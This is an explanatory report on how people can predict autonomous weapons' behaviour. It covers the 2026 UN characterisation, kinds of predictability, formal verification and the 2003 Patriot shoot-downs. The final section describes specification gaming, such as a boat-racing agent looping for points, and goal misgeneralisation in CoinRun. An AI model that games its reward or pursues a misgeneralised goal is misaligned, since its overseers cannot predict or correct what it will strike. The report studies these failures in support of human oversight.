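# Predicting the Behaviour of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Human Oversight

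## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does predicting one mean?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages (attacks) targets without further human intervention. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed to shoot down incoming missiles, entered service in 1980. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) notes that it searches for targets, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has destroyed them, with no operator input during the engagement, and that more than twenty other states have adopted it. Loitering munitions, a cross between a missile and a drone, circle over an area until they detect something to attack. The Israeli Harpy, for example, homes in on radars. Some attack drones in the war in Ukraine let a pilot mark a vehicle and then guide themselves through the final approach,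 so jamming the radio link at that stage does not stop the attack.

A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, reported in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) that existing autonomous weapons generally ran on simple, rule-based software. It cited a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count of 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting, 49 of which met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. At the time, nearly all autonomous weapons attacked objects rather than people, under live human supervision, in places with few civilians, such as the open sea. Sari expects machine learning and better sensors to let them attack more kinds of targets in more kinds of places.

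### The characterisation of September 2026

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where they have argued over a definition in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). On 4 September 2026 the group adopted one by consensus. The definition, quoted in Sari's EJIL: Talk! blog post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers one or several weapons and the technology "operating together" with them, if the whole is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, without intervention by a human operator. The definition is not binding. In November 2026 the convention's review conference gave the GGE until the end of 2028 to work out an instrument, but put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to JURIST's *UN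 arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The most important word in the characterisation is "capable". Before the adoption, the group's chair put several understandings on record, which are preserved in an automatic United Nations transcript. The characterisation depends on what a system can do, regardless of its design purpose or primary function, and the group had considered and rejected proposals framed in those terms. A weapon is also covered when its user specifies only a class of targets and the system selects the objects within that class. The chair contrasted this with cases where the people planning the attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation.

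Parts of the definition remain unclear. Earlier drafts counted a component only if it was "functionally integrated" with the weapon, which would exclude a weather station whose data a missile battery can do without. The chair held that "operating together" means the same. Sari doubts this because, in a network of many sensors and launchers, the sensor that finds the target may differ from one attack to the next. It may therefore be impossible to list the parts of "the weapon" beforehand, which would make its behaviour harder to forecast. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, consider the phrase about loss of life far too broad, because a weapon built only to destroy equipment can still kill, for instance when debris from an intercepted missile falls on a town.

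The United States instead distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by how the operator uses them. Its statement to the GGE, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), describes a weapon that is semi-autonomous when the operator identifies one particular tank, and autonomous when the operator sends it to loiter and find tanks on its own. A capability test, read literally, would classify that weapon as autonomous in both cases. The American distinction is more useful for studying prediction because what people can foresee depends heavily on how they use the weapon.

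### What the user does not know

On the usual understanding, an autonomous weapon works from a target profile supplied by its user rather than drawing up its own list of targets. The profile is the sensor pattern or set of features that the weapon treats as a target, and the user normally also sets an area and period of operation. The software triggers an attack when sensor data match the profile. Someone who fires a guided missile at a chosen building knows what it should hit, where, and roughly when. The ICRC (2026) stresses that the user of an autonomous weapon knows none of these things, because events in the surroundings trigger the strike.

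In a hypothetical case, a commander who wants to destroy an enemy's air-defence radars launches a munition that searches a 10 km by 10 km area for up to two hours. Its target profile is the radio signature of military radars. When its receiver registers a match, the munition flies to the source and detonates. If it finds no match within two hours, it should end its flight without attacking anything. At launch, the commander has set the type of target, the search area and the time limit, but does not know which radar the munition will hit, if any, when and where it will strike, or who will be nearby.

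This example is close to weapons that exist, and it is one of the easier cases. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) identifies military radars, tanks and warships as military objectives by their nature. Such a radar is unlikely to have become a civilian object by the time the munition arrives, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may well have gone back to carrying commuters. Even with radars, the commander must consider the people around the target and anything else that might emit a similar signal.

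The worry is partly legal. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks. The ICRC argues in its 2019 paper that they will struggle to meet those duties if they cannot foresee what activating the weapon will lead to. How much foresight the law requires is disputed, but it must require some, so it matters what exactly a person foresees when they call a weapon "predictable".

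### Predictability, understandability and reliability

In everyday use, "predictability" can refer to several different properties. Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, distinguishes technical from operational predictability and treats understandability separately. Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs its functions as it did in testing, given known inputs and conditions. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate a system's actions and effects in a particular real use. Understandability is how well a given person can grasp why the system does what it does. The engineer who wrote a weapon's software may understand its behaviour even if the soldier who launches it does not. Reliability is how often a system performs its intended function without failure under stated conditions.

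The ICRC divides the subject slightly differently. It uses predictability in the narrow sense to mean knowing how a system carries out its task, and in the broad sense to mean knowing the outcome of using it in particular circumstances. The broad sense roughly corresponds to operational predictability. The narrow sense overlaps with both technical predictability and understandability, which is one reason people in this debate can use the same word to mean different things.

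A person can understand exactly how a weapon works and still be unable to predict whom or what it will strike. The ICRC's example is the anti-personnel landmine. A good mine reliably detonates when something above a certain weight presses on it, behaves in the field as it did on the test range, and is easy to understand. But the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it or when. That unpredictability made mines indiscriminate in most of the places where armies used them, and led to the 1997 treaty that prohibits them. The ICRC makes the same point about anti-radar loitering weapons. Even if an engineer explained every line of the munition's code to the commander in the example, the commander would still not know where the enemy will switch on a radar.

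A weapon can also have some of these properties without the others. If the munition's fuze fails on one flight in five but everything else happens as it did in the tests, the weapon is unreliable but fairly predictable. If the weapon recognises targets with a neural network, a program that has learned its rules from examples, it might match its test scores in service for years while nobody, including its designers, can say why it accepts one object and rejects another. The ICRC regards this as an extra layer of unpredictability, because the surroundings determine when the weapon acts, as they do with a mine, and the user also cannot follow the process by which it does so.

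A weapon's predictability depends on how and where it is used. The US delegation asked the GGE to consider whether fears of "inherently unpredictable" weapons rest on a characteristic of the weapons or only on assumptions. The ICRC partly agrees. It says that predictability and reliability depend on the environment, the system's interaction with it and the complexity of the task, and that users can make the consequences more predictable by restricting the task, the area and the time. But it holds that any weapon triggered by its surroundings will keep some unpredictability, however tightly the user restricts it. A claim that a weapon is predictable is therefore incomplete without the place, duration and targets of its use.

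### The next action, the frequency of outcomes and the outer bounds

People who ask what the munition will do may also want different kinds of forecast. They may want to know its next action, such as whether it will dive on the source of a signal its receiver has just picked up. They may want to know how often, over many flights, it hits a military radar, something else, or nothing. Or they may want to know the limits of what could happen, such as the farthest point it could reach on its fuel or the radius within which its warhead could kill.

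A casino cannot predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, but it knows the frequencies very precisely, and a limit on stakes caps what it can lose on any one spin. A landmine will almost certainly explode when someone steps on it, but nobody can say what share of its eventual victims will be civilians. Its effects are confined to a fixed area but have almost no limit in time. Testers of an image-recognition system may have a good estimate of how often it errs on pictures like those in the test, yet be unable to tell which picture it will get wrong next or to list everything it could mistake for a target.

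Frequencies are easy to misread. Suppose, for illustration, that one flight in a hundred ends in a strike on the wrong object. A commander who launches fifty such munitions faces a probability of 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 40 per cent, of at least one wrong strike, but cannot tell from this figure which flight it will be. The calculation also assumes that the flights are independent. If a civilian transmitter in the search area resembles a military radar, every munition sent there may make the same mistake, so many wrong strikes could occur together even when the average error rate is low.

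### In the loop and on the loop

How much people must rely on forecasts made before launch depends on what they can still do afterwards. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The ICRC's 2019 paper describes border sentry guns that picked out people on their own but needed human authorisation to fire. Strictly speaking, a weapon in that mode does not attack autonomously, though a software change may be enough to remove the approval step. With a human on the loop, the system attacks unless a supervisor stops it. The US Department of Defense's definition of autonomous weapons, which Lundgren and Wood take as typical of the field, includes these supervised systems.

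According to the ICRC, a person on the loop needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working means of doing so, such as a radio link. The ICRC adds that the supervisor must know how the system is about to behave in order to judge when to intervene. Engineers call this predictive control, and it requires a fairly predictable environment. Supervision therefore moves some of the forecasting from the hours before launch to the seconds before an attack. Air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before their operators could switch them off. In the example, an operator with a data link could call off the munition's dive, but without one, the launch is the last human decision. People disagree about whether either arrangement amounts to meaningful human control.

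### Who predicts, and from what

The work of prediction falls to several people, who do it at different times and with different things in front of them.

| Who | When | Information | What they try to foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | During development | Specification, software, simulations, any training data | How the system will respond to the inputs it is likely to meet |
| Tester | Before the weapon enters service | Measured results from trials and simulations | How often it succeeds and fails, and under which conditions |
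| Legal reviewer | Before a state adopts the weapon, and again after major changes | Specification, test reports, intended uses | Whether forces can use it lawfully in the expected circumstances |
| Commander | Before each use | Intelligence about the area, approved conditions, a summary of test performance | What it will strike in this place during these hours, and who may be near |
| Operator | At activation and, with a link, during the flight | Training, manuals, a live display | Its next action, early enough to intervene |
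| Investigator | After an attack | Logs, recordings, wreckage, witnesses | In hindsight, what the others could have foreseen |

The ICRC borrows a distinction from the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons between control by design, which people exercise during development, and control in use, which they exercise at activation and afterwards. Knowledge of the weapon and knowledge of where it will be used are split between people in much the same way. The designer of the radar-hunting munition may know its receiver in detail but have no idea which valley it will fly over. The commander knows the valley, or at least has a recent intelligence report on it, but has probably never seen the software. Most of what the commander knows about the munition comes from documents that other people wrote, often years earlier and with other locations in mind.

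## What does a specification tell reviewers about behaviour?

A specification states in writing what a weapon must do and under what conditions. It exists before the weapon is fired, so it is usually the earliest evidence of how the weapon will behave. A reviewer who predicts from it starts with the rules and the weapon's surroundings, then works out which events would lead to an attack.

For the munition that searches a 10 km by 10 km area for military radars to attack, the reviewer would begin with the target profile, which might be a frequency band, a range of pulse lengths and a range of intervals between pulses, all taken from recordings of enemy radars. The reviewer would then look at the decision threshold, which is how closely a signal must fit the profile for the software to treat it as a match. The permitted modes determine whether the munition may then attack at once, must wait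 for an operator's approval, or may only report the match. The approved conditions are the environments, targets and tasks for which the state has tested and cleared the weapon, for example open desert with few civilian transmitters.

The reviewer then has to use intelligence about the area to list everything there that could satisfy the profile, because no specification contains that list. It will include the enemy's radars, but it might also include an airport radar, a weather radar, a ship's navigation radar, a friendly unit's equipment or a decoy. Designers can raise the threshold to reject more of these unintended targets, but the munition will then also miss some military radars, because their signals vary too.

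In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016) treats knowing where an autonomous system will fail as part of controlling it. The list of things that could wrongly match the target profile therefore matters as much as the description of the intended target.

### Following a rule from input to action

With a rule-based system, a reviewer can trace each action back to the input that caused it, and anyone else with the same rule and inputs will reach the same answer. Suppose the munition starts its dive if and only if four conditions hold: the mode permits an attack, less than two hours have passed since launch, the estimated position is inside the area, and the match score has stayed at 0.8 or above for three seconds. In the 47th minute, 2 km inside the boundary, the receiver picks up a signal that scores 0.86 for three seconds. All four conditions hold,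 so the munition dives. With a score of 0.74, or a position 100 metres beyond the boundary, it would have flown on.

Some weapons in service have chains about as short as this. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a speaker at an expert meeting describes Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles. Its radar detects an incoming munition, its computer works out whether the munition would hit the vehicle, and if so, the system fires small metal balls at the munition. Another speaker describes C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells over military bases. Its computer uses a constantly updated feed of civilian and friendly flight paths to determine where it may fire. A reviewer can fully understand that rule but would still need the feed to know where the gun will be free to fire at a given time.

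Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every case in a model, whereas tracing covers one case at a time. Engineers describe the system as a set of possible states with rules for moving between them, and write down a property, such as "the munition never begins a dive while its estimated position is outside the area". A program then searches every state the model can reach for a violation, or constructs a proof that no sequence of inputs can cause one. If the search finds a violation, it usually produces the sequence of inputs that causes it, so the engineers know what to repair.

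The result is a theorem about the model and holds only under the model's assumptions. The property above concerns the *estimated* position. If an enemy jams satellite navigation and the estimate drifts by 3 km, the munition can dive on something well outside the area without contradicting the proof. The engineers could assume that the estimate is never wrong by more than 50 metres and prove a stronger property about the true position, but someone would then have to show by other means that the assumption holds over a battlefield. The engineers also cannot prove that the munition never attacks a civilian transmitter, because the receiver does not measure whether a transmitter is civilian. They can prove that it never attacks a signal outside the profile, which is a much weaker guarantee.

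Another difficulty, as Scharre points out, is that as systems become more complex, they can interact internally and with their surroundings in too many ways for anyone to verify their behaviour under all conditions. Forty independent yes-or-no conditions allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. Verification software can group states that behave alike instead of checking each one, but this works best on small, orderly components, such as the rule that keeps the munition inside its area.

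### Two radars and fifty other emitters

Suppose the reviewer has traced the rules and accepts the proofs, and the area holds 2 military radars and 50 other emitters. The munition matches each military radar with probability 0.9 and each other emitter with probability 0.02. If it could examine everything in the area, it would be expected to make 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 true matches and 50 × 0.02 = 1.0 false ones. False matches would then make up 1.0 / (1.8 + 1.0), or about 36 per cent, of the expected total.

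The munition has a specificity of 98 per cent, which means that it correctly ignores 98 per cent of non-targets. That sounds hard to square with a false share of 36 per cent, but non-targets outnumber targets here by 25 to 1, so a small error rate has many chances to produce an error. With the same munition and the same two radars, the share changes greatly with the number of other emitters:

| Other emitters in the area | Expected true matches | Expected false matches | False share of expected matches |
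|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 50 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 36% |
| 200 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 69% |

If the enemy has withdrawn both radars before the munition arrives, every match is false. Even if a manufacturer reports the 0.9 and the 0.02 accurately, a commander needs some idea of what is transmitting in the area to know how far to trust a match.

The chance that a single munition strikes the wrong object also differs somewhat from the 36 per cent, because the munition detonates on its first match. If it encounters the 52 emitters in random order and errs independently on each, that chance is about 29 per cent.

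The independence of false matches is as doubtful across emitters as it is across repeated flights. The average of 0.02 could also mean that one weather radar causes a false match every time and the other 49 emitters never do. The expected number of false matches would still be 1.0, but a commander who knew about the radar could prevent the false match by moving the search area. Reviewers cannot distinguish these situations using a specification that contains only the average. The probabilities have to come from testing, which has its own difficulties.

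### What the documents leave out

Designers do not write down all their assumptions about a weapon's surroundings and use. In February 1991 a Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, reports that a timing error made the system's tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without a reboot. A proof that tracking stayed accurate over a short run could have been correct without helping that battery, because its computer had been running for longer than the proof covered.

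A specification can also set tight limits on the attack but none on what the system does before it. At the ICRC's meeting, one speaker imagined a ground robot with strict limits on what it may target but complete freedom over its route. It could drive through a village on the way and cause damage there, which reviewers would miss if they read only the targeting rules.

Interactions between components are harder to spot, because each component may meet its own specification. For example, a receiver can report signals correctly and a navigation unit can stay within its stated error, but together they can still produce a wrong location if one runs half a second behind the other. Connected weapons add combinations of components that no single manufacturer's documents cover.

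A learned component replaces some of the written rules that a reviewer would otherwise read. If a neural network scores the signals, the specification may still contain a threshold of 0.8, but the rule that produces the score lies in numerical weights set by training. A reviewer can follow the arithmetic without learning what kinds of signal will score highly. The training data are the nearest substitute for a written rule and are worth examining. If they contain no weather radars, there is little basis for predicting how the network will treat one. The reviewer can still trace the ordinary code around the network, such as the area and time limits. Speakers at the ICRC's meeting suggested a similar division for weapons that keep learning in service, which would be free to adapt in some functions and strictly limited in others. One speaker still thought that adaptation would raise serious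 doubts about predictability, since the documents would then describe only the weapon's starting point.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. A battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station with a small crew. The crew is in the loop in Patriot's semi-automatic mode and on the loop in its automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, explains that Patriot's role in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, though crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused any damage.

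In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The Patriot system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew fired, and the missile killed both men aboard the Tornado.

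The classification rule was part of the cause. Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a jet descending towards its airfield met them. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the threat from Iraq.

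A reply to the encrypted IFF query would still have prevented the classification. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground staff had checked the encrypted mode before engine start and found it working. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode, but the battery did not have the codes for that mode loaded, possibly because it was isolated. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider information about air traffic that might have led them to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

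The crew also had little time to decide. The British board of inquiry put it at about one minute, while John Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) puts it at less than 10 seconds. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and took part in the laboratory's study of the shoot-downs. The British board believed that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms.

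US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the investigation found the crew had fired in perceived self-defence, within the rules and without negligence. The British board's longer list of causes is more useful for prediction because a reviewer should ask what the rest of the system does when a transponder fails.

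After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before each shot, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that Hawley attributes to radar interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile there, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the impact killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

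The system would fire if it had classified a track as a ballistic missile, was in automatic mode and had a launcher ready. Standby meant that no launcher was ready, and the order reversed that. Anyone who had listed these three conditions could have predicted the order's effect, but commanders had introduced the standby procedure in the middle of the war. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that the Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, under which operators must explicitly consent to an engagement.

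Central Command's account of the F/A-18 shootdown differs from Hawley's. According to its summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the centre then ordered the launch. Each unit's report made the others more confident. The summary does not explain why all three made the same mistake, but interference between radars would. According to *Machine Failing*, Patriot radars that operated close together and followed the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles. If that happened here, the second battery's report was not independent confirmation, because its radar had helped to create the error.

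### What people knew beforehand

Planners with a rough idea of the coming air traffic could have estimated much of the danger before the war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the campaign, while Patriot had to stop nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board estimated that, with some 60 Patriot units deployed, there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even very unlikely failures could kill someone. Two of the 11 US engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft, which is about one error per 20,000 sorties. The calculation is the same as for the radars and other emitters, but here the error rate was far lower and non-targets outnumbered targets by far more.

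They also had evidence that the errors would occur. The Board wrote that the poor performance of the encrypted IFF mode was "not exactly a surprise", since many training exercises had shown it, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported an Army briefing that made the same point about exercises in the region. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's software misclassified targets. According to Hawley, developers did not fully correct this in later upgrades, and the information did not reach operator training. They assumed crews would compensate, and no tester checked whether crews could.

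The automatic mode's history should have worried a careful reader of the design. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that its engagement logic came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked in lower, more crowded skies, where classification mistakes were much more likely. Early studies found the logic too "brittle" for use against ordinary aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode. That changed after 1991, when crews used the mode against Scuds and the Army became very confident in it. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about this reliance on automation. He recalls that a technical specialist on the Army's later investigation told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

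That story is Hawley's own, and a general warning about automation is easier to match to events afterwards than to act on beforehand. However, the Defense Science Board and the Army's briefing support his claim that the identification problem was well known. The F/A-18 is a harder case because *Machine Failing* treats the ghost tracks as relatively unpredictable and difficult to discover during development. Crews did encounter such errors during the war. According to a CBS report quoted in the AI Incident Database, operators saw spurious ballistic missiles on their screens and wondered whether they were real.

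*Machine Failing* mostly blames the way the Pentagon buys software for how little was done with what people knew. Officials fix the requirements at the start, contractors build to them, and the soldiers who will use the system get a serious say only near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Hawley makes the same criticism, but he also calls the shoot-downs "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex, tightly connected systems inevitably produce. The first explanation fits the Tornado better, since the broad criteria, the unreliable IFF and the crews' trust in the system could all have been discovered beforehand. The two explanations are difficult to separate for the F/A-18, because the interference was obscure but the effect of readying a launcher in automatic mode was not.

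Later tests support part of Hawley's argument. When the Army tested new Patriot software meant to correct the problems of 2003, similar errors kept occurring, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley concludes that specialists can predict very well what kinds of errors people and automated systems will make together, but that their ability to predict the timing and number of those errors is "very weak". In 1992 he could warn that crews would trust the automation too much, but he had no way of knowing that the first aircraft they shot down would be a Tornado returning to Kuwait.

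## What can be inferred from the objectives a system is assumed to pursue?

When a weapon's rules are too numerous to trace, or lie in the weights of a neural network, a reviewer can still ask what the system is meant to achieve and predict that it will do whatever serves that objective. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes this method using a chess computer. An opponent taking the physical stance would predict the next move by working out what happens in the computer's circuits. This would take far too long, though it is the only way to foresee a breakdown. An opponent taking the design stance follows the program and assumes that every part works as intended, which is how a reviewer traces the radar-hunting munition's four conditions for a dive. An opponent taking the intentional stance assumes that the computer plays well and predicts that it will make the move that best leads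 to checkmate. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design, so opponents had to rely on the intentional stance.

In the method Dennett (1981) described in *True Believers*, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given what it has been exposed to, works out what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on both. For a weapon, the "beliefs" are the sensor data and stored maps available to its software. The method narrows the possibilities but seldom predicts a single action. In a typical chess position, many moves are legal but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. Similarly, a commander may be unable to predict a drone's route but still expect it to avoid the missile sites on its map.

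### When a goal predicts and when it only describes

Dennett expects the intentional stance to be useful when there is reason to think a system is well designed for its goal and the other stances are impractical. Planning software fits this description best. A planner generates possible courses of action, scores each one (for example, the value of reaching the target minus the fuel used and the exposure to enemy fire) and carries out the one with the highest score. Anyone who knows the scoring rule and the planner's map can work out its choice without following its search through the options.

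The assumption that a system pursues an objective applies less exactly to reinforcement learning. A program acts many times, usually in a simulator, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that actions followed by a high reward become more frequent. The trained program often behaves as if it were maximising the reward, but the reward formula may exist only in the training software, so the program may never compute it in service.

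The rule-based munition dives on any signal that meets its conditions and otherwise flies on. A goal describes this behaviour only loosely and can produce wrong forecasts. Someone who assumes that the munition "wants" to destroy the enemy's air-defence radars would wrongly expect it to ignore a weather radar whose signal meets those conditions, and perhaps to wait near a military radar that has just gone silent. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the early Harpy as predictable because its tracking functions are simple, so the design stance is enough. A goal also describes an image classifier only loosely. Someone who assumes that the classifier's goal is to "recognise tanks" can predict only correct answers, not which pictures it will get wrong.

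Attributing goals to a weapon is useful to a reviewer only if it predicts something that the reviewer could not easily have predicted without it. Dennett's example is a lectern. One can claim that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and so predict that it will not move. The prediction is correct, but everyone already knew that the lectern would not move, and the goal was chosen to fit.

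### Inferring an objective from behaviour

Sometimes nobody can simply look up the objective, because the weapon belongs to an enemy or because training produced it. Observers then have to work backwards from what the system does, using Bayes' rule:

P(objective | actions) ∝ P(actions | objective) × P(objective)

After an observer has seen a system's actions, the probability that the system has a given objective is proportional to how probable those actions would be if it had that objective, multiplied by how probable the objective seemed beforehand. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) used this rule in *Action understanding as inverse planning* to model how people infer the goals of others. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched dots, described to them as aliens, move through mazes and rated how likely each one was to be heading for each of three marked places. The model that best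 matched the ratings allowed an alien to change its goal on the way.

The models differed in how they accounted for a detour. If a munition turns away from a radar and then comes back, an observer could attribute this to imprecise control, a change of target or an intermediate waypoint. Each explanation fits the path but leads to a different forecast.

Suppose engineers replace the munition's targeting rules with a program that has learned in a simulator what to attack. In 100 test sorties it always dives on the military radar. One reviewer thinks it has learned to attack military radars, and another thinks it has learned to attack the strongest transmitter in the area. The military radar was always the strongest transmitter on the test range, so both objectives predicted every dive equally well. If the program takes the best action for its objective 95 per cent of the time, the probability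 of 100 such dives is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.006, under either objective. The tests multiply the odds between the objectives by the ratio of these two probabilities, which is 1, so odds of 50:50 before the tests are still 50:50 afterwards. A thousand more sorties of the same kind would not change them.

Suppose the munition flies over a valley where a civilian weather radar transmits more strongly than the military one. It would most likely dive on the military radar if it pursues the first objective, and on the weather radar if it pursues the second. Baker and colleagues forecast future actions by averaging over the possible objectives, weighted by their probability. If these are the only two transmitters, the chance of a strike on the weather radar is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.5, despite a perfect test record. A reviewer who started at 9:1 in favour of the first objective, perhaps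 because the engineers had rewarded only hits on military radars, would put the chance at 0.14. That reviewer's greater confidence comes entirely from knowing about the training, not from the 100 sorties. A single test with a stronger civilian transmitter would shift the odds by a factor of 19.

The problem also arises outside this contrived example. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under the standard models of goal-directed behaviour, many different reward functions fit the same conduct. If the effects of actions then change, even in a single state of the environment, two functions that fit the old behaviour can disagree as much as the paper's measure allows. The theorem covers every mathematically possible reward function, including absurd ones. Reviewers can rule out many of the absurd ones, but only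 with prior knowledge, because the observed behaviour is not enough to exclude them.

Observers can learn more about a system's objectives by choosing the environments in which they observe it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) offers a procedure for selecting a limited number of environments in which rival objectives would lead to different behaviour. For the munition, these might include a range with a powerful civilian transmitter, or one with a military radar that stops transmitting halfway through the approach. Weapon testers can build only some of the environments they would like, and they may not think of the rival objective until after an accident.

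### Intended, coded and learned objectives

A trained system has an intended objective, which is what its designers mean it to achieve, and a coded objective, which is the reward or score they write down. It may also have a learned objective, which is the one that best predicts its behaviour after training, and any two of the three can differ.

In specification gaming, a system scores highly on the coded objective by doing something its designers did not intend. OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a program trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course rather than for finishing. The program steered the boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent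 more on average than human players. Someone who assumed that the program was trying to win the race would have predicted its behaviour badly, but a careful reading of the scoring rule could at least have led them to suspect a loop.

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that attacks construction sites and fireworks because its coded objective is to reduce the sound of gunfire. A sensible reviewer would probably catch such a crude objective, but the flaw in a score that counts only destroyed radars would be easier to miss.

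A system can remain competent in a new situation but pursue a goal that only coincided with its coded objective during training. This failure, called goal misgeneralisation, can occur even when the coded objective is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Further experiments favoured the explanation that the agent had learned to move right, rather than to head for the tall wall that stood beside the coin in training.

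Success rates can hide the fact that a system is not pursuing its assumed objective. In the replication *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the coin in 59 per cent of levels, only slightly more than the 55.5 per cent achieved by a baseline agent. When the researchers watched the standard agent, they saw that it was not seeking out the coin and ran straight past it. They thought its small advantage might come only from being better at avoiding hazards.

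Langosco and colleagues found that the problem shrank greatly when they placed the coin randomly in only 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere in it. Both results are encouraging, but the researchers already knew which feature to vary.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why a wrong objective can survive training. Training may stop once a program's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within a set margin of the best possible. A program that pursues the wrong objective everywhere can still meet this standard if the share of training situations in which that objective leads to noticeably worse results than the right one is no larger than the margin. For example, if a civilian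 transmitter is the strongest in 1 per cent of simulated sorties, always attacking the strongest transmitter lowers the average score by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score could therefore produce either a program that does this or one that pursues the right objective. The theorem shows that this can happen but does not give a probability.

One proposed way to keep a program from learning the wrong objective is to have an adversary keep choosing the training situations in which the program falls furthest short of the best possible result. In theory, this rules out large failures caused by a wrong objective, provided trainers can simulate the situations that would reveal it and reward the right action in them. In experiments, existing versions of the method did better than ordinary training but sometimes still produced the wrong objective.

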